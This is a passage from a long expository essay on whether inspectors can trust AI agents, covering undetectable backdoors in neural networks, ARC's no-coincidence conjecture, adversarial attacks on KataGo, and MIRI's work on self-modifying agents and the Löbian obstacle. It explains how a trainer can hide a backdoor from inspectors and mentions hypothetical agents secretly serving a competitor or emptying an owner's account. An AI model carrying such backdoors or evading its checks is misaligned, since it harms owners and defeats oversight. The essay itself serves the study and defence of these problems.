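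The second result applies to inspectors who have the network's weights, the training data, and the random numbers used in training. The trainer follows the agreed method exactly but chooses the random numbers dishonestly. No efficient inspector can tell the resulting backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The proof covers two fairly simple training methods, one of which produces networks with a single hidden layer. For one method, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and for the other, that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden among randomly connected ones.

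If an efficient checker approves a certain fraction of honest networks trained in one of these ways, it must approve almost the same fraction of backdoored ones, because otherwise anyone could use its verdicts to tell the two apart. So an efficient checker that never approves a backdoored network must also reject almost every honest one.

The bank can avoid this by getting more than the finished network. For example, it could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company used them in training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this works when the company provides only computing power, but is much harder to arrange when the bank also relies on the company's expertise in designing the training.

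A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), proves that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without detecting it or even seeing the code. A simple example illustrates the idea behind its methods. Suppose the correct output *f*(*x*) is a weighted sum of the inputs, with all arithmetic done modulo some large number. To find *f*(*x*), we can pick a random *r*, run the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtract the second output from the first. Each input on its own is completely random, so an attacker who chooses *x* can't get a trigger through to the model. But this depends on the structure of the correct answers, and deciding whether an invoice is genuine has no obvious structure of this kind.

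Attackers also have less power if they can only tamper with the labels on training examples. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that no efficient method can learn. If training teaches the model to recognise triggers from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same training to get a model that also recognises the triggers.

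Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the secret was a key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which an inspector who has just received a model is unlikely to have. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, so it doesn't contradict the 2022 result. Both the network's weights and how the network was produced therefore matter to an inspector.

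### The no-coincidence conjecture

The results so far concern programs built to be hard to understand. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, suspect that code that nobody has deliberately disguised also contains an explanation for anything very surprising it does, although the explanation may be hard to find.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, we would expect an explanation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates the principle for circuits, as the idea that any surprising behaviour has a short deductive explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a precise conjecture.

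The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are built from gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. Each circuit has 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. Let *P* be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a verifier that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit and an "advice string", and meets two conditions:

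- For every circuit that has *P*, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such advice string.

It would be an extraordinary coincidence for a random circuit to satisfy *P*. If *n* is 10, there are 2^20 inputs that end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. If the outputs behaved like independent random strings, the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10^445.

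Some circuits have *P* for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones, and the advice string only has to include this fact. The conjecture is that every circuit with *P* has some explanation that a verifier can check, even if the explanation isn't a proof.

If a verifier accepted exactly the circuits with *P*, NP would equal coNP, which is unlikely. Take any circuit *C* with *n* inputs and one output. We can build a reversible circuit on 3*n* bits that changes nothing if *C* outputs 1 on the first *n* bits, and flips the last *n* bits if *C* outputs 0. The reversible circuit has *P* exactly if *C* never outputs 1, so a perfect verifier would provide short proofs for a coNP-complete question. ARC's verifier avoids this consequence because it may wrongly accept some circuits.

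The verifier has to accept some circuits that lack *P*. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Such a circuit has about a 37% chance of having *P*. The verifier must accept all the ones that do, and the only evidence an advice string can offer is probably that the first *n* bits never change. The circuits without *P* share this feature, so the verifier will presumably accept them too.

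Researchers at the Alignment Research Center want a similar result for neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a random network would, so by the same reasoning something in its structure should explain its success. The researchers hope programs can use this explanation to notice when a model produces an output for an unusual reason and to estimate the probability of very rare failures, though they don't expect people to be able to understand the explanation. If the conjecture proved false, they might change their research direction.

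Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC suspects that if it is true, ZFC can't prove it, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has *P* by chance. Refuting the conjecture would be at least as hard as proving that NP and coNP differ, because if they were equal, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true.

One later result strengthens the conjecture, assuming that translating one of these problems into another doesn't preserve the verifier's mistakes too well. We can translate each circuit into a second one that lacks *P* exactly if the verifier was wrong to accept the first. A new verifier requires acceptable advice for both circuits. It still accepts every circuit with *P*, but rejects some of the circuits that the old verifier wrongly accepted. Repeating this step makes the share of wrongly accepted circuits as small as we like, but the verifier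 may become much slower.

To recognise a surprising neural network, we first need to know what an unsurprising one does. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, use a standard approximation to show that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU doesn't, because it is never negative, but subtracting a suitable constant from its output makes it do so.

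They then state a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with *n* inputs, each 1 or −1, and *n* outputs. The property they use, that no input makes all the outputs negative, is supposed to be rare but doesn't seem to be. There are 2^*n* inputs, and each has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of making all the outputs negative, so if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks should have the property. No verifier could accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. The conjecture would make more sense with a rarer property, such as no input making the first half of the outputs all negative.

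Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their no-coincidence conjecture is true. They think its truth would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network, while its failure would suggest that impenetrable circuits are common and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

Even if ARC's conjecture is true, its verifier wouldn't protect an inspector from a hostile author. The 99% refers to random circuits, and an attacker can choose one of the exceptions. For example, they could submit an unlucky circuit that doesn't change its first *n* bits and point this out in the advice, and the verifier would probably accept it. The conjecture also implies only that good advice exists, and it doesn't provide a way to find it. Someone who obfuscates a program may be able to explain it by handing over the original, but nobody starts out with an explanation of a trained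 network.

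## Can a less capable reasoner predict a more capable one?

An inspector may be unable to foresee an agent's actions simply because the agent is better at the task, even if nobody has disguised its code. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge on a version of this problem. Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this difficulty whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

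### The argument from copying

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains the difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all its moves.

This rules out perfect prediction but allows a good deal of partial success. Any competent player can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. In Go, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches an AI's suggested moves 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). But someone who could predict 90% of Deep Blue's moves might still lose every game because of the other 10%.

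The principle has two conditions. First, the domain must be too complicated for perfect play. Someone who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly already knows all the good moves, so a more intelligent opponent can't find a better one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that extra thinking must improve the results. It wouldn't help much in guessing a random 128-bit password, for example, because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one.

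The other condition is that the predictor has no machine to help. Deep Blue's programmers could find its next move by running the program, but not by working it out in their heads.

### Confidence in the result

As a chess program improves, we become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty and illustrates it with an imaginary program called RandomBlue.

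Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its move at random using the probabilities you gave for Deep Blue. Your predictions for any single turn are the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and, if you play reasonably well, you expect to beat RandomBlue. You expect different results because you know that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win.

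If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely because it looked bad, you therefore expect to win sooner, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, it has probably found something you missed, and your chances of winning have fallen.

Professional Go players reason like this about computers. In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game and said afterward that KataGo's third move was completely unexpected and had made his preparation useless. A report on the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), said that when an AI leaves an unsafe group of stones undefended, its human opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready.

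This inference depends on assumptions about the agent's ability and aims. If the payment agent from earlier sections refuses an invoice that looks genuine, its owner might conclude that it has spotted a clever forgery. That would be reasonable if the agent were good at spotting forgeries and were trying to protect the owner. If it were secretly working for a competitor, the unexpected refusal would be a bad sign, and a worse one if the agent were more capable.

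### Running the program by hand

A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its exact moves. On this view, Deep Blue is faster than us at chess but not better.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who spent one minute on each position would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations, so the prediction would be correct but would come long after the game. The commenter accepts that the principle holds when time is limited, and every real inspector has limited time. The time hierarchy theorem also rules out a general shortcut.

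An inspector with a computer as fast as the agent's can run the code on any input they have, but may be unable to judge the answer. A weak chess player who runs Deep Blue will see its move without knowing whether it is brilliant or a mistake.

Vinge's principle describes a different limit from undecidability. No inspector, however intelligent and however much time they have, can decide for every program whether it halts, though they may be able to decide it for a particular program. Vinge's principle concerns a particular inspector and a particular agent, and the limit can disappear if the inspector improves. It also applies to programs that always halt, such as a chess program that must move within three minutes. The program's move is decidable, but a weaker opponent still can't predict it.

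### How complex a predictor must be

Vinge's principle is an informal argument that doesn't define "more capable" exactly. Legg (2006) proved a related result about program length in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. A predictor guesses each bit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the bits before it, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

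For any predictor, we can write a program that generates a sequence it always gets wrong:

```
history = []
while True:
    bit = 1 - predictor(history)
    output(bit)
    history.append(bit)
```

For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each bit it predicts. This program contains the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence it produces is hardly more complex than the predictor. Therefore a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must have a complexity of roughly *n* or more. Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions doesn't help, because the program can output whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. A similar argument applies to running time, since flipping the prediction adds almost no time.

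Under the theorem, a simple predictor can still succeed on some complex sequences. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every bit after the first million. Legg also shows that a single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates reasonably quickly. It does this by trying all short programs and seeing which ones fit, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of bits. For the output of practical programs, the obstacle is therefore the predictor's running time, not its length.

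Legg also shows that we can't prove how good very powerful predictors are. Given any formal system that proves only true statements about predictors, we can write a program that searches its proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, then outputs that predictor. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus enough bits to write down *n*, which is about 20 bits if *n* is a million. If the search succeeded, this short program would output a predictor whose complexity must be about a million, which is a contradiction. So for large enough *n*, no such proof exists, even though the predictors exist. Legg estimates that the limit is around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. That is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

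Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He also applies this to agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. But the theorem concerns predictors that eventually learn every sequence up to some complexity, and an AI could be extremely useful without learning them all. The theorem also limits proofs of ability, while the inspector wants a proof that the agent won't do something, such as exceed a spending limit.

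### Agents that hear the prediction

A very simple machine can also defeat a predictor if it learns the prediction first. In Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the example is a box with a red light and a green light:

```
def box(prediction):
    if prediction == "green":
        return "red"
    return "green"
```

Anyone who has to tell the box which light it will flash will be wrong, however much time, information or computing power they have. Under Vinge's principle, by contrast, a more capable predictor may succeed.

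Michael Scriven used this kind of behaviour in 1965 to argue that human actions can be unpredictable in principle, even in a deterministic universe, where the laws of physics and the present state fix everything that happens later. Pierre-Simon Laplace had claimed in 1814 that an intelligence with complete information could predict the entire future of such a universe. The box obeys deterministic laws, so it seems that this intelligence should be able to predict it, but the box's behaviour seems to make that impossible.

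Scriven also considered a version in which nobody announces the prediction, and the device works it out by simulating the predictor. The program `defiant` did the same when it ran a copy of its own inspector. Speed does matter here, because the device has to finish simulating the predictor before it acts, while the predictor has to work out what the device will do. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson rejected Scriven's claim to have proved that such predictions must fail.

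Ismael's own solution is that determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the universe can make the prediction. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events fixes what happens next only if it leaves nothing out, because an unlisted object could interfere. Somebody inside the universe could keep collecting facts forever without establishing that the list was complete. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) similarly argue that determinism implies predictability for an observer outside the universe but not for one inside it. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) thinks the paradox shows only that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to disprove it.

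Syrakos's modest reading is enough for an inspector, who doesn't need to predict the whole universe. The box is easy to understand from its code, and someone who doesn't tell it their prediction can correctly predict that it will flash red if told "green". Announcing a prediction is a problem only if the agent can make it false. An inspector can safely tell the payment agent that it will never send more than $1,000, because the `if` line prevents it from sending more. But a prediction that it will pay tomorrow's electricity bill could fail because the agent heard it.

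### Trusting the result without knowing the moves

Under Vingean uncertainty, we can be confident that a strong player will win, but how reliable that confidence is depends on what supports it. In checkers, a proof supports it. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and provided a strategy that never loses.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of perfect play from all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forwards from the start until they reached positions whose results they knew. This search examined roughly 10^14 positions, about one in five million. It could skip most of the others because a strategy needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Such a strategy covers every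 move the opponent could make, so its guaranteed result doesn't depend on predicting the opponent. The project began in 1989, and an important computer error could have invalidated the result, so the team checked its results for consistency and had parts of the calculation independently verified.

No one has a comparable proof for full-size Go. Confidence in Go programs came from their records against strong opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed how misleading such a record can be. They trained opponents, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's neural network to see how it would respond, which is the kind of machine aid that Vinge's principle excludes.

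The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version that did not search ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The rule stopped this attack completely, but a new adversary found another weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was about to be captured. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

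The adversaries lost even to amateur Go players. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy also works against several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

This is consistent with Vinge's principle, because KataGo was worse than an ordinary human player in positions with these rings, so a human could predict its mistake. But it shows that an agent can be far better than people in nearly every situation and still be worse than them in some that an opponent can create. Someone who saw KataGo ignore a threatened ring and assumed that it had a clever plan would have been wrong.

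KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting some training games from positions containing such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against it. One used a larger ring and won 56% of games against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions per move. Another used an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away two stones, and won 91% of games against a slightly older version that searched fewer positions per move.

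Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary took turns adapting to each other. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. A Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, had the same weakness. The new ring attacks looked much alike to human players, who found them all easy to handle, but training KataGo to resist one often didn't help it resist the next.

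In the 2026 match, Shin beat KataGo by more ordinary means. After losing the first game, he won the second by opening with a long standard sequence that settled much of the board early. He avoided fights again in the third game and won. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he started that game with a lead of 18.5 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, so the match doesn't show that he was the stronger player. It shows how a weaker player can protect a lead by giving a stronger one fewer chances to use its strength.

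### Bounds, invariants and aims

An inspector can do something similar by limiting an agent's possible actions. The rule against early passing is an invariant, like the payment agent's spending limit, and it worked whether or not anyone could predict KataGo's moves.

To prove that such a limit is enough, the inspector has to know all the relevant ways the agent can act. Arbital points out that tic-tac-toe stops being a simple game if a player can bribe or distract the opponent. The payment agent can't exceed its limit through `send`, but if it can also write emails, it might persuade its owner to raise the limit or pay a bill by hand. A more capable agent is more likely to find a route the inspector never considered, so a bound on the total amount that leaves the account is safer than a list of forbidden actions.

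The inspector may also be able to work out what an agent is trying to do. Yudkowsky observes in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to believe it was trying to win, even though they didn't know what moves it would make, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations and which results it preferred. Reasoning about a more capable agent in general terms, without predicting its exact actions, is called Vingean reflection.

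A trained neural network's aim is harder to identify because its weights don't contain a readable statement of it. Knowing the aim also doesn't guarantee that the network will achieve it. KataGo's search favoured moves that its network rated as likely to win, including in the games where it lost its ring of stones. Its users were right about its aim, but the network's estimates were wrong.

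## Can an agent prove that a smarter successor can be trusted?

An agent that rewrites its own code, or builds another agent to replace it, has to decide whether to trust a program that may be smarter than itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this decision as its test case for Vingean reflection. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) justified the choice by arguing that people were less likely to build a superintelligence directly than to build a generally intelligent system that later improved itself. The safety of the final system would then depend on how well the first one had reasoned about its successors.

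Soares and Fallenstein accept that existing verification methods could ensure that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. An AI general running a whole war would be a different problem, because it could devise strategies nobody expected. Yudkowsky points out that, under Vinge's principle, an agent has to approve such a successor's design without knowing its exact future actions. The agent therefore has to prove a statement that begins "for every action the successor takes".

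MIRI's researchers started with formal logic, partly because engineers already use it for software that must not fail, such as autopilots. MIRI's *New report* acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but calls proof the best formal model then available for reasoning about an agent in general terms.

### A successor that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the basic model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A parent agent is deciding whether to switch on a successor, which acts only when it has a proof that its action meets the goal. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use a version in which one component suggests actions and another checks them. In outline, the successor looks like this:

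```
def successor(situation):
    action, proof = suggest(situation)
    if is_proof(proof, T, "this action is safe"):
        return action
    return do_nothing
```

`T` is a formal theory such as ZFC. "Safe" stands for any condition the designers have defined exactly, and we assume doing nothing is safe. (In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an action passes if it is at least as good as a default action.) The intelligence is all in `suggest`, which doesn't have to be trustworthy because `is_proof` rejects invalid proofs.

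By reading this code, the parent can prove statement 1:

1. If the successor does anything other than `do_nothing`, T proves that the action is safe.

The parent wants to conclude that every action the successor takes is safe. For that, it also needs statement 2:

2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.

Someone who trusts ZFC would accept statement 2 at once. But the parent also acts only on proofs in T, so it needs a proof in T of statement 2.

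If the successor had already proved that a particular action was safe, the parent could go through the same steps and prove it for itself. The parent needs statement 2 only because it has to vouch for all of the successor's proofs before the successor has found them.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that rules out a proof of statement 2 in any theory worth trusting. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

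The proof is short if we start from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Let T* be T with "P is false" added as an axiom.

1. T* proves that P is false, so it also proves that T does not prove P.
2. If T does not prove P, then T* is consistent, because any contradiction in T* would give T a proof of P by contradiction. T* can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
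3. By Gödel's theorem, T* is therefore inconsistent.
4. A contradiction in T* gives T a proof of P by contradiction, so T proves P.

Let P be "emptying the owner's account is safe". If T proved statement 2, it would also prove "if T proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove P. The same argument works for every other action, so a parent using T could approve any action. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T would prove that the default action is the worst possible one, because every alternative would be at least as good.

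So if T is reliable, it doesn't prove statement 2, and the parent can't use this argument to approve a successor that relies on T. This problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the parent.

In this example, the parent understands the successor's code well enough to prove statement 1, but it gets stuck because it can't prove that its own axioms are reliable. Rice's theorem is not the cause. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out in a footnote that an AI can keep to programs it understands, as a human engineer does.

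### Weaker successors and postponed tasks

The parent can avoid the obstacle by using stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be ZFC with added axioms saying that whatever ZFC proves is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent is using plain ZFC and can't approve any more successors. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only raise the limit to 1,000 rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, since each successor must use weaker axioms than its parent, even if it is much better in other ways.

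We could instead write a theory that includes statement 2 about itself as an axiom. Logicians know how to construct one, but by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show how an agent that uses this theory could go wrong. The agent's only goal is for somebody to press a button, at any time. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it waits. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never presses the button.

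An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this argument, because it can't assume that whatever its future self proves is true. It therefore presses the button now. The Löbian obstacle prevents a real mistake here, and a good workaround must let an agent approve sensible successors without letting it postpone its task forever.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a method called parametric polymorphism, in which parent and successor share one theory that contains an unspecified whole number, κ. Roughly, if the theory proves something about κ, an agent may conclude that it is true of κ − 1. Suppose the goal is to stay within a spending limit for κ steps. A successor with the same theory and goal acts only if it has a proof that it will stay within the limit for κ steps, so the parent may conclude that it will do so for κ − 1 steps. Adding the parent's own first step gives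 the κ steps that the parent had to prove. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor. The guarantee covers only κ steps, although no agent in the line can tell that they are about to run out, because κ is unspecified.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an account of a MIRI workshop, describes another weakness of this kind of agent, which can trust a copy of itself about later decisions but not about the current one. If it saw an identical copy solve its current problem, it couldn't save time by taking the same action. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent trusts future versions of itself only because they are in the future.

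In 2013, Fallenstein found a different solution that uses an infinite sequence of theories. Each theory proves only true statements, and each proves that the next is consistent. An agent that moves along the sequence can rewrite itself any number of times. The method works for statements of the form "at every time *t*, this condition holds", if a program can check the condition for each *t*. "Never sends more than $1,000" has this form, but "presses the button at some point" doesn't, so the agent can't use the theories to justify putting off pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares also show how to express a requirement about total reward in this form, if later rewards count for less and less.

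Each theory in this sequence can be used to show that the next one is trustworthy, but not that it is trustworthy itself. According to the workshop account, agents designed this way can trust slightly altered successors but not themselves unaltered, so they would want to rewrite themselves every time they examined their own code. Other proof-based agents with a strict safety requirement may conclude that they should destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

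An agent has the same difficulty trusting its own notes. Suppose it proves a hard theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads the entry a week later. It can infer that it proved the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting agents act on "it is provable that P" as though it were P, and likewise on "it is provable that it is provable that P". This makes the notebook usable, but according to the workshop account, it doesn't solve the original problem of approving a successor.

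Using a weaker logic to avoid Löb's theorem doesn't help the parent agent much. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose beliefs never conflict but who don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in this logic, which may make it a better model of human belief. But the successor's code contains a proof checker for T, and Löb's theorem applies to proofs in T whatever logic we use to describe belief.

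### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that is only 99.9% sure of its own reasoning may not need statement 2. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can assign consistent probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it allows for a tiny error. Fallenstein later found that an agent based on this system would postpone pressing the button in almost the same way as one based on proofs.

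*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, takes a more practical approach to probabilities for mathematical statements. A traditional test of rational belief is that nobody can offer you a set of bets that you would accept but are certain to lose money on. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain in *Understanding Trust* (2025), this test is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who has calculated further than you can always find such bets. A logical inductor has to meet an easier standard. It sets prices for bets on mathematical statements and keeps revising them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

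Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its future self, roughly in the sense that if it assumes it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of at least about 90%. It doesn't have to know what the later calculation will be. Löb's theorem doesn't turn this trust into a proof of everything, because the trust is only approximate. But the result describes long-run behavior, and Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A parent that has to approve a successor today can't tell from the theorem whether it has been thinking for long enough.

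*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that estimates quantities using arguments weaker than proofs. If the program found an argument that there is an argument for a quantity being large, it could raise its estimate without first finding the second argument. The paper considers it plausible that the program could trust itself in this way, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply. Unlike a proof, the estimate wouldn't be final, because a later argument could overturn it.

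### Agents with no reason to change themselves

A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent does not want to change it, so the property repeats from one version to the next like tiles. Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected value. They begin with cases where an ordinary agent of this kind would want to rewrite itself.

In one such case, a being called Omega, who can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

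Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for an agent to rewrite itself. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the coin landed, so it pays the $10 without modifying itself.

If an updateless agent picks its responses to all possible situations at once, the tiling result is easy to prove. But Demski and colleagues regard this as unrealistic, since the agent never has to trust a later decision. Their main theorem is about an agent that chooses each response separately, as the need arises. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes it pressed red the first time,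 it will press red again, though pressing green twice would have earned more.

The theorem is that, under certain assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The main assumptions are:

- A modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and can't force further modifications.
- The agent gains nothing from the modification itself. Rewriting its code so that it will press green later is worth exactly as much as pressing green later without a rewrite.
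- The agent knows which decision rule it will follow, though not which action the rule will select.
- Problems of coordination like the one with the buttons don't arise.
- The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as if it already knew the best action.

Demski and colleagues admit that the last assumption is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of Vinge's principle. They also say that such theorems are still far from providing much practical advice.

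Under these assumptions, the agent has almost nothing to gain from a smarter successor, since it already expects to choose as well as possible. The theorem helps explain why an agent might keep its way of making decisions, but not how it could approve a better one. It also applies whether the agent's aims are good or bad, so an agent that wanted to empty its owner's account would have no reason to change how it makes decisions either.

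*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the strongest assumption. The agent's preference for modifying itself can be no larger than its error in judging the value of its later choice. In repeated decisions the agent learns, and its average error shrinks towards zero. But to guarantee this without restricting the environment, the agent has to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. Some of those combinations may be disastrous if the agent has access to a bank account, and an agent that makes a decision only once cannot experiment.

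Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describe follow-up work on tiling in which separate instances of an updateless agent can communicate, an idea from Garrabrant. In *coherent care*, Demski discusses another drawback of updateless decision theory, that somebody has to supply the agent's prior (the probabilities it starts with). It isn't clear what those probabilities should be, or which mathematical truths an agent should know before it has done any thinking.

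### Keeping part of the agent fixed

Many self-improving agents could avoid the Löbian obstacle. If the payment agent is allowed to rewrite only `choose`, the `if` line keeps every later version within the spending limit, even if the new `choose` reasons incorrectly. Statement 2 matters only when a successor's safety depends on whether what it proves is true.

Some safety conditions are too complicated to check with an `if` statement, and the agent may need a proof that an action is safe. Its designers can install a fixed proof checker that blocks any action without a valid safety proof in T. Since they already trust T, no part of the system has to prove that T is reliable. The agent could replace the checker with a faster one if the designers allowed it to install any checker that provably accepts only valid proofs in T. This requires the agent to prove a fact about the new checker's code,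 which Löb's theorem doesn't prevent. But the agent could never adopt stronger axioms, and it would be following its designers' rule instead of judging for itself whether the change was safe.

Weaver makes a similar suggestion in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). If the second agent may only think and the first takes all the actions, the first only has to accept particular conclusions, not everything the second might ever conclude. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

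In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) builds a working example, a programming language that can change its own rules while a program is running. Every change must pass a gate that requires a proof that existing programs will still give the same results. One change that passed gave the expression `(2 3 4)` the value 24, by treating the number 2 as an instruction to multiply, while `(+ 1 2)` still gave 3. The gate rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The gate's own rules can change, but only through another gate one level up. The program that checks the proofs stays fixed throughout.

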